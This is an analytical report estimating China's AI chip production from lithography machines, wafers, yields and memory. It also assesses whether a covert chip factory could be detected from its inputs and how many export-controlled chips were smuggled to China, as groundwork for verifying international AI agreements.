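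British estimates of how soon Iraq could restore its biological weapons capability or make agents became shorter between 1997 and 2002, as inspectors lost access. In December 1997, with inspectors still in Iraq, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) judged that the country could regain a significant biological weapons capability within months. The inspectors left a year later. In January 1999 the JIC said that Iraq could make agents within weeks, and in February 2002 that it could make significant quantities within days. Over the same period it described its knowledge as "limited", "patchy" and "unclear".

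Officials told the Committee of Privy Counsellors that the change from months to weeks came from reports that Iraq had asked to buy much more growth medium than its civilian needs were likely to require. The same comparison with civilian needs had exposed a real programme in 1995. This time, nobody knew whether Iraq had received the medium, and there were no longer any inspectors to look for it.

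## China's output of AI chips, estimated from machines, wafers and memory

The electronics company Huawei designs most of China's AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes dies for them. Outsiders know where SMIC's main factories are, but neither company publishes how many Ascends it makes, so analysts estimate the number from wafers, yields and memory. Their estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. No archive or inspection has yet shown which estimate is right, and Epoch AI describes all the sales figures in its public database, including those for Huawei, as estimates.

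### From machines to wafers

Lithography machines limit how many wafers a fab can process. Suppose, with invented figures, that one machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs for 600 hours a month, making 90,000 exposures. If each wafer needs 45 exposures, the machine supports 2,000 wafers a month. Export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, so SMIC uses older ones and prints its finest layers in several passes. If that raised the exposures per wafer from 45 to 60, the same machine would support only 1,500 wafers a month.

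Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of foreign tools in 2024, according to *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, but most chips are not AI chips. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimates that Huawei's own network of fabs spent $7.3 billion on foreign tools that year. It also describes two SMIC buildings joined by an automated track that can carry wafers. American rules restrict one building, but the other may import tools because it officially makes older kinds of chip. An analyst with every supplier's sales records would still not know which tools were being used to make AI chips.

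Most estimates therefore start from wafers. SMIC makes Ascend dies with a "7-nanometre-class" process, a label that now refers to a generation of technology rather than a measurement on the chip. According to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), SMIC reached volume production with this process in 2023, five years after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate SMIC's capacity for this or more advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, and call these figures conservative.

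China uses some of those wafers for phone chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says China makes more than 50 million phone chips a year. One recent Huawei phone chip measures 137 square millimetres, so about 460 fit on a wafer. If 70 per cent of them work, 50 million phone chips need roughly 13,000 wafers a month. That would leave at most 32,000 of the 45,000 wafers for Huawei's AI chips and other designers' chips. One of those designers, Cambricon, hopes to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

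### From wafers to finished chips

Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Suppose, purely as an illustration, that SMIC gives it 5,000 wafers a month, each with 80 dies, and that 40 per cent of the dies work:

5,000 × 80 × 0.4 = 160,000 good dies, enough for 80,000 chips

If Huawei has only 200,000 memory stacks that month, it can finish 25,000 chips, and 110,000 good dies go into storage. Raising the die yield to 60 per cent would put another 80,000 dies into storage without increasing chip output. Better packaging would increase output, because a failed package wastes its memory as well as its dies. If one package in five fails, Huawei finishes 20,000 chips instead of 25,000.

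The figure of 80 dies per wafer is calculated from the sizes of the die and the wafer. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, and a 30-centimetre wafer has the area of 106 such dies. Fewer fit because rectangular dies leave unused space around the wafer's round edge, and a standard approximation that accounts for this gives 80.

Yield also depends on size. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and any defect ruins a die, so the yield is e<sup>−D × A</sup>, where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI uses this model to compare phone chips with AI chips, assuming that 70 per cent of the phone chips work. The same density of defects, about one for every four square centimetres, gives these results:

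| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 mm² | 460 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |

Both Ascend chips have two dies, so a wafer would yield 25 of the newer Ascend 950s but only 7 of the 910Cs. The true yields are probably higher than the model's estimates, because AI chip designers can include spare circuits to replace defective ones. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how Nvidia does this.

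The table suggests why Huawei made the 950's dies so much smaller, even though this made each chip slower. Epoch AI thinks the company wanted a better yield. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, takes the slower chip as a sign that SMIC is struggling, and suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the earlier 910C dies. These explanations are compatible, because a fab that cannot make large dies well has good reason to switch to small ones.

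### Yield, allocation and packaging

Nobody outside the companies knows the yield, the share of wafers that goes to AI chips or the share of packages that work. McGuire's interview with ChinaTalk includes two sets of values, one that he considers generous and one that he thinks is low but possible. Combined with 45,000 wafers a month, 80 dies per wafer and two dies per chip, they give very different annual totals:

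| | Generous | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that work | 30% | 10% |
| Wafers allocated to AI chips | 50% | 25% |
| Packages that work | 75% | 50% |
| Finished chips a year, if memory is plentiful | 2.4 million | 270,000 |

The two totals differ by a factor of nine, although both are based on the same machines and wafers. Neither is a forecast, because 45,000 is a year-end rate and memory may limit output further. But they show how one analyst can put SMIC's output at a few hundred thousand chips a year and another at millions.

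Patel and colleagues' estimate is nearer the high end. They argue that SMIC could produce more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. That is right if about half the dies work, because a million a year would then take 5 per cent of the wafers. With a yield of 10 per cent, a million would take 23 per cent.

They also write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies every month. That cannot be correct for dies as large as the 910C's, because 20,000 wafers would hold only 1.6 million of them, even if every one worked. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives the figure as several million chips a year, which is more likely what they meant.

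### Dies and memory in storage

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei, as well as using dies made by SMIC, obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, these were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, an older chip with one die, and 1.05 million 910Cs.

Patel and colleagues also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips contain roughly 2 million dies. Even if Huawei lost a quarter of its packages, it would have needed only about 2.6 million, so TSMC's dies could have supplied both years' output without any from SMIC. Shipments in those years are therefore poor evidence of SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC made enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs,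 but that many had to wait for memory.

Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that supports part of this account. The teardown found TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, but examining a few chips cannot show what share of the total had foreign parts.

Huawei's suppliers stockpiled memory too. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. They estimate the total Chinese stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

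Epoch AI also estimates how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, which hold 16 gigabytes (GB) each, giving it 166 million GB. It then subtracts about 122 million GB for chips already made, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. That estimate falls to 150,000 if Huawei's share was 70 per cent and rises to 410,000 if it was 90 per cent.

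### The estimates compared

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000". By December, McGuire was describing Kessler's upper limit on Huawei's capacity as the number of AI chips that China would make.

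Press reports of Huawei's plans use different units again. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives a 2026 target of up to 1.6 million dies, including dies in storage, which would be enough for about 800,000 two-die chips.

The last column below converts the estimates to H100-equivalents (H100e) so that they can be compared. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C counts as about 0.79 H100e and an Ascend 950 as about 0.5. A 910B has half the logic of a 910C, so it counts as about 0.4. The column uses these ratios except for Epoch AI's own total for 2026.

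| Year | Source | Published figure | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 chips, mostly 910Bs | 200,000–300,000 |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | capacity of 200,000 chips or fewer | up to 160,000 |
| 2025 | McGuire, median case | 400,000 910Cs | 320,000 |
| 2025 | McGuire, high case | 800,000 910Cs | 630,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 chips, mostly 910Cs | 580,000 |
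| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 200,000–240,000 |
| 2026 | Huawei's target, from Gulf News | up to 1.6 million dies | 400,000–630,000 |
| 2026 | McGuire, median case | 1 million chips, half of them 950s | 650,000 |
| 2026 | McGuire, high case | 2 million chips, half of them 950s | 1.3 million |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 |

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives a much lower figure for 2024, citing reports that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs, or about 80,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 chips almost matches that of Patel and colleagues. The match is only weak support for either estimate, because both rely on the same stockpile of 13 million memory stacks.

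The Commerce Department's figure for 2025, 200,000 chips, is a quarter of the 800,000 estimate, but the two may measure different things. If Kessler meant chips that Chinese factories could make from start to finish, his figure is compatible with shipments of 800,000 chips built largely from foreign dies and memory. This is a guess, because he did not publish his method. Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, his prepared statement to Congress a year later, contains no new figure for Huawei.

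Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate 805,000 finished chips for 2025 and forecast 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. McGuire instead attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, which would support the Commerce Department.

Estimates can also differ because of how they convert chips into a common unit. The Institute for Progress estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have a 21-fold advantage over China in computing power made in 2026 if Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated by 8-bit operations, and a 49-fold advantage if they are rated by 4-bit operations. In testimony to the US Senate, Feith cites the institute's estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. Much of the gap between that estimate and Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips comes from the difference in units. A B300 does 6.75 times as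 many 4-bit operations as an Ascend 950, so by that measure the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's total equal about 160,000 B300s.

### Memory as the bottleneck

Patel and colleagues based their low forecast for 2026 on memory. They expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM and depend on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. SMIC could make dies for millions more, but they would be unusable without HBM.

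Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million chips by adding four sources of memory:

| Memory | Chip | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM obtained by the end of 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The two analyses nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support. But Epoch AI counts 950DTs, which need only four stacks each, half as many as a 910C, so the 240,000 chips in its estimate contain fewer than a million stacks. Their combined computing power is about 120,000 H100e, compared with roughly 200,000 or more in the forecast by Patel and colleagues.

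Half of Epoch AI's total consists of 950PR chips, which appear to substitute a slower, cheaper kind of memory, similar to that in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Patel and colleagues had mentioned this option but considered it unsuitable for the leading language models. The 950PR moves data less than half as fast as the 950DT, and Huawei designed it for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed. Counting chips therefore overstates what Huawei gained from the substitution.

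The number of 950PRs is also Huawei's plan, not an independent measurement. Epoch AI takes it from a press report, and Moolenaar says Huawei announced it. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's expected shipments, but half of that total was Huawei's own figure.

The total also conflicts with Huawei's earlier target, reported as at most 1.6 million dies, because 1.5 million chips with two dies each need 3 million. Huawei may have raised its target, or someone may have confused dies with chips. The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei's secret chip lab on national TV* (2026) repeats the target of 1.6 million dies but also reports orders for nearly 800,000 950PRs on top of a similar number of older chips. Together, those chips would need about 3.2 million dies if every chip had two.

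Timing matters too, because memory production is growing fast. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Multiplying the final rate by 12 gives 360,000 wafers for 2026, but steady growth would give only 210,000. Epoch AI allows five months from wafer to chip, so many of those wafers would not become finished chips until 2027. Adjusting for both the growth and the delay reduces its estimate for Chinese HBM by a factor of four. The delay may be longer for dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate of eight months for an Ascend, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC.

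Memory may not remain the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028. If Huawei then used more logic per gigabyte of memory, SMIC's wafer output could become the bottleneck.

### Earlier forecasts

TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, although the law had barred Chinese designers of AI chips from using foreign fabs since October 2022. Grunewald and Phenicie wrote in December 2023 that these designers had been cut off from foreign fabs. A ceiling calculated from SMIC's wafers alone would have left out what was probably the larger source of dies.

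In October 2024, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala knew that Huawei had obtained wafers from TSMC, but judged the quantity "relatively low volume" compared with SMIC's production. Within a year, SemiAnalysis had concluded that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would fill at least 36,000 wafers. The teardown supports revising the TSMC quantity upward, but the size of the revision is SemiAnalysis's own estimate.

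The forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips for 2026 also looks much too low, although it can only be compared with an estimate for an unfinished year. Patel and colleagues assumed no smuggling and no useful substitute for HBM. If Epoch AI is right, the forecast's estimate of Chinese HBM was reasonable, and the error came from the other sources of memory.

### Interests in high and low figures

McGuire argues that American policy has given chip companies a reason to exaggerate Chinese production. If the government lets them sell China only chips slightly better than those China makes, they benefit when Chinese chips seem good and plentiful. Huawei also has reason to announce high targets, which may reassure customers who are deciding whether to stop buying from Nvidia.

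Supporters of export controls can use a low figure as evidence that the controls work. McGuire wants to keep the controls. Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on China, told a hearing that 750,000 950PRs amounted to less than a week of American production after adjusting for quality. Epoch AI's figures support his claim, since those chips equal about 380,000 H100e and Nvidia alone makes about 440,000 H100e a week.

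Readers can't always tell from an analyst's policy preference which way an estimate is likely to be wrong. Patel and colleagues give a high figure for SMIC's wafers and a low one for Chinese memory, and use both to argue for stricter controls. The wafer figure suggests that China is still buying too many tools, and the memory figure suggests that restricting memory works.

McGuire doubles his median estimates to guard against his own preference. He calculates that even with 2 million chips in 2026, Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Using a high figure is sound here because his conclusion holds even if the estimate errs in Huawei's favour. It would not help someone estimate how many chips China could set aside for a secret project, where the difference between 200,000 and 800,000 chips a year matters a great deal.

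## Whether a secret chip factory could be inferred from its inputs

Outsiders know where Huawei's chips are made but disagree about how many are made. A government that wanted AI chips outside an international agreement might instead build a secret factory, and analysts would have to infer its existence from the machines, materials and people it used. Several proposals for policing AI agreements assume that no one could build such a factory today. That assumption seems right for the most advanced chips but is less certain for slower AI chips made on older machines, and counting machines does little to resolve that uncertainty.

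### The case against a secret factory

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They also point out that the supply chain contains few firms. Besides ASML and the three main memory makers, it depends on TSMC, which makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory.

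A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the AI chip supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate". Its notes add that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a fuller draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on this concentration of production to track new chips. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect a covert supply chain.

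These are mostly judgements about engineering. Koopmanschap and Barten do not calculate how many machines the smallest useful factory would need. They concede that the argument weakens if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, because a smaller and simpler factory would then be enough. Even so, they expect the factory to be easier to find than the data centre holding its chips. *Additional research for Plan A*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

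### What a chip factory needs

The largest chip factories, or "gigafabs", finish about 100,000 wafers a month and have about 250,000 in progress at any time, according to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*. The average wafer therefore spends two and a half months in the factory, where it goes through thousands of steps. The table gives rough judgements of how useful each input would be to an analyst looking for a secret plant.

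| Input | Suppliers | What outsiders can see | Can a buyer stockpile it? | Does ordinary chipmaking mask it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML only | Every sale | Yes | Not in China, which has bought none |
| Older lithography machines | ASML and a few others | Sales and customs records | Yes, for many years | Yes |
| Spare parts and servicing | Mainly the machines' makers | Service visits | Parts only | Yes |
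| Photoresist (light-sensitive coating) | A few, mostly Japanese | Trade records | For months | Yes |
| Gases | Several | Trade records, deliveries | Partly | Yes, as do other industries |
| Water | Local | Pipes and treatment works | No | Yes, as do other industries |
| Power | Local grid | Lines and substations | No | Yes, as do other industries |
| Cleanroom construction | Specialist contractors | Satellite images | No | Yes |
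| Engineers | Few with the right experience | Recruitment, informants | No | Largely |
| HBM | Three large firms and CXMT | Sales records | Yes | Only partly |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few others | Equipment sales | No | Partly |

Water and power use is better evidence of a plant's current activity than machine purchases are, because a plant cannot easily store water or power, while a machine bought in 2022 may be idle or may have moved. But it is more useful for watching a known factory than for finding an unknown one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a particular factory has shut down. To find new factories, it suggests watching for construction and controlling lithography machines and wafers.

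### How many machines a small factory needs

Suppose a secret factory processes 2,000 wafers a month, a fiftieth of a gigafab's output. At the yield calculated earlier for Huawei's Ascend 950, each wafer would provide 25 chips. The factory could make 600,000 chips a year, or about 300,000 H100e, if it had enough memory and lost no chips in packaging. The total would be about 60 per cent higher with SemiAnalysis's defect density for SMIC, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

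SMIC prints its finest layers on *immersion* machines, which shine deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Older machines have to do each of the dozen or so most critical steps two to four times, for a total of roughly 92 to 116 passes. At 100 passes per wafer, the small factory needs 2.4 million passes a year.

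Fedasiuk and Torres give the same figure, 2.4 million, as the theoretical limit for one machine. That figure assumes 275 wafers an hour for every hour of the year, which no real plant achieves. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* gives a record of 4,600 wafers in a day for one immersion model, about 70 per cent of that rate. Breakdowns probably explain little of the difference, since ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* claims more than 97 per cent availability for an older model. Machines also lose time waiting for wafers and changing patterns.

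| Rate of use | Passes per machine a year | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.4 million | 1 |
| Record rate every day | 1.7 million | 1.4 |
| Half the record rate | 840,000 | 2.9 |

The factory might need fewer immersion machines than this, because cheaper machines without the water film could print many of the coarser layers, but a manager would want a spare. Two to four immersion machines is a reasonable range.

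Equipment for the small factory would cost roughly $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion, if its three immersion machines made up a quarter of the budget. Fedasiuk and Torres value about 90 such machines at $5 billion to $7 billion, or $55 million to $80 million each. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts lithography at nearly a quarter of global spending on chipmaking equipment. The estimate is about 2 per cent of the $38 billion that Chinese buyers spent with the five largest foreign toolmakers in 2024.

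### How many machines China has

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese firms bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024. ASML shipped 129 worldwide that year, and about 70 per cent of its sales of these machines went to China. If China's share was 67 per cent, the estimate is four machines too high, which is as many as the small factory would need. Analysts also need the right share for each year, because China's was only 26 per cent in 2022 (Taipei Times, 2025).

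The total is even less certain. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's fleet at "several hundred". A 10 per cent error in an estimate of 300 would be 30 machines, enough for about ten small factories.

Published counts also mix different kinds of equipment. In 2023 the head of ASML's Chinese business said the company would have close to 1,400 machines in China by the end of the year. SemiWiki reported that this count included measuring equipment as well as lithography machines. At about the same time, press reports said ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023), the company explained that 600 was the number it aimed to be able to make each year for the whole world.

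Most of the known machines are already used for other production. If each ran at half the record rate, SMIC would need about 64 of them for its estimated capacity of 45,000 advanced wafers a month. Many of the rest make memory or older kinds of chip, so three machines that were unaccounted for would not stand out.

Inspectors with ASML's records would do much better, because they could check each machine on a list. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's staff often carry it out in China, so the company should know where many of its machines are. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop this servicing at five leading Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. If it worked, the bill would reduce what the machines could produce, but it might also end the visits that help outsiders keep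 track of them.

### Older processes and smaller quantities

ASML's monopoly on its most advanced machines does not prevent China from making AI chips. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without them. Fedasiuk and Torres put the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre process at 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. These costs would ruin most commercial chipmakers, but a government might accept them for a secret programme, as the Soviet Union accepted the cost of mining very poor uranium ore.

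Slower chips are a less attractive way to avoid the bottleneck. If an older process provided only a tenth as much computing power per wafer, a factory would need 20,000 wafers a month and 20 to 40 immersion machines to match the small factory's 300,000 H100e a year. The chips would also use more electricity for the same work, which would make the data centre easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten's argument is therefore strongest for large amounts of computing power.

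The inference is much weaker for small amounts. At the Ascend 950's yield, 10,000 H100e would require only about 800 wafers, or 80,000 passes, which one machine could complete in 17 days at the record rate. A factory needs at least one of every essential machine no matter how few wafers it processes, so building a factory for 800 wafers would be very wasteful. Those wafers would be less than 2 per cent of SMIC's estimated monthly capacity. At this scale, unrecorded production at a known factory seems a more likely risk than a secret factory, and inspectors would have to look for a small amount of unaccounted production. Scher and Thiergart consider inspections of known factories, with cameras, stock audits and interviews, highly feasible within a year.

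The purpose of even a large factory can be uncertain. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes Huawei as directing a "clandestine network" of fabs and toolmakers. Three chipmakers that the committee had linked to this network, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five big foreign toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The suppliers knew that the plants existed and what equipment they bought, but outsiders disputed whom the plants worked for. The United States restricted sales to these three only in December 2024.

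Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* (2025) notes that satellite images had also shown Huawei's large new sites in Shenzhen. These cases suggest that a big chip factory is hard to hide, although the evidence excludes any factory that nobody found.

### Machines made in China

According to Brookings (2020), only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold lithography machines in 2020 that could make chips with features of 90 nanometres or less at scale, so an analyst could treat foreign sales as almost the whole supply. That assumption is becoming less safe. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) identified a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion machines. The company reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

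Five machines are few compared with the 131 immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2025, but they would be enough for the small factory if they worked as well as ASML's, which they do not yet. Potkin's source expected further testing, and JP Morgan analysts warned that building a handful of machines is very different from building ones reliable enough for mass production. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* adds that China's machines depend on critical foreign components, mostly from Japan. Analysts could therefore use exports of those components to help estimate how many machines China can build.

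Aishengna had attracted little attention and has no website. Its two state shareholders set it up in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. Reuters found its capital, owners and address in company and recruitment records, but learned from a person familiar with the matter what the company was making.

### The secret prototype

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for immersion machines. They produce this light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and collect it with extremely precise mirrors. Each machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $250 million. ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

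In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a government laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The team had finished it in early 2025, most of a year before the public learned of it. The project began earlier, but Reuters does not say when, and the "six-year" effort in its report refers to China's wider drive for self-sufficiency in chips. In April 2025, when the prototype could already produce EUV light, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

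The project's most important input was experience. Former ASML engineers led the work, and Reuters' sources thought that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. About 100 recent graduates took apart and rebuilt parts from older machines. The laboratory got parts from old ASML machines and second-hand dealers, sometimes through intermediaries, and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

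Some of this left public traces. Reuters found auction listings for old ASML equipment, patents on EUV light sources and a research institute's advertisement offering lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries. These could also have come from open research or ordinary chipmaking. Chinese media had claimed in March 2025 that Huawei was about to begin trial production with EUV, but no primary source confirmed it. Testimony from people who knew about the project finally established that the machine existed, much as informants had explained the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld.

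A prototype is still far from a factory, and by December 2025 this one had not produced a working chip. Its optics were far less precise than those in ASML's machine, and it filled almost an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's is about the size of a school bus. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and the first commercially available chips made with the technology came in 2019. The Chinese team may be faster because it knows that the method works and has parts to copy. However, there are only enough salvaged parts for a limited number of machines, and a factory would need a steady supply of new parts.

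More recent announcements do not narrow the gap much. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reported that a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date. That autumn a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a light source with a claimed output of 15 watts. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* compares this with the 250-watt sources that ASML introduced in 2018 and 2019. At 15 watts, a machine would need about 17 times as long for each exposure. The real difference is probably larger, because Langdao seems to have measured its light before it reached the collecting mirrors, where much of it is lost. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

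### Looking for the equivalent of calcium

The Bitterfeld calcium was informative mainly because few ordinary users needed it so pure. Immersion machines would be much less informative. The small factory's three machines would be about a thirtieth of the number China bought in 2024 alone, and no one could tell from the machines which chips they would make. Finding an EUV machine in China would be much more informative, but only because China isn't supposed to have any.

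HBM is a closer match because its main use is in AI chips, and the notes to the draft treaty suggest identifying such chips partly by their large amounts of it. If the small factory's 600,000 chips needed four stacks each, as the Ascend 950DT does, the factory would need 2.4 million stacks a year. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million in 2026. A secret order larger than the country's whole expected output would be very hard to explain as ordinary business.

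An analyst relying on this comparison could miss a secret factory that uses stockpiled foreign HBM or makes chips without HBM, such as the Ascend 950PR. The comparison will also become less informative if CXMT expands as Epoch AI expects, because 2.4 million stacks would then be a much smaller share of CXMT's output.

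## Chips missing from the accounts

A government that cannot build a chip factory in secret can still secretly collect chips from known factories. Outsiders can estimate this hidden stock by subtracting the chips whose owners they know from all the chips ever made, or by adding up reported smuggling cases and allowing for undetected ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) uses the second method to estimate how many AI chips reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls. Many of these chips probably belong to ordinary Chinese technology firms, which might declare them under a future treaty. But the study gives the best public indication of how many chips can change hands without the seller's government knowing.

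### The reported cases

Epoch AI began by listing diversions, cases in which chips reportedly left the legal supply chain on their way to China. It took these cases from indictments, court documents and press investigations, and left out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
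| Total | about 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases make up nine-tenths of the computing power, and both are uncertain. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The prosecutors specifically allege in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but they also allege that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived.

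Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are the difference between two counts, like the 17 tonnes of growth medium in Iraq. Some may have been in storage or in transit when Nvidia counted. Epoch AI allows for between zero and 50,000 diverted chips. If Megaspeed diverted none, and only half of the Supermicro servers arrived, the cases would total about 100,000 H100e instead of 282,000.

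### Allowing for undetected smuggling

To get from the reported cases to a total, Epoch AI in effect calculates:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of reports that are accurate × share that arrived ÷ share of smuggling detected

Nobody has a list of undetected cases, so Epoch AI estimated the last factor, the detection rate, from research on other crimes. Its median estimate is 25 per cent, in line with rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It considers this higher than the rate for some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier deals. The main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent.

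Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each factor, but a simpler calculation shows which one matters most. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100e. If 80 per cent of the reporting is accurate, which is Epoch AI's median, about 153,000 remain. The total then depends on the detection rate:

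| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's simulation gave a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, so better information about the known cases would narrow it very little.

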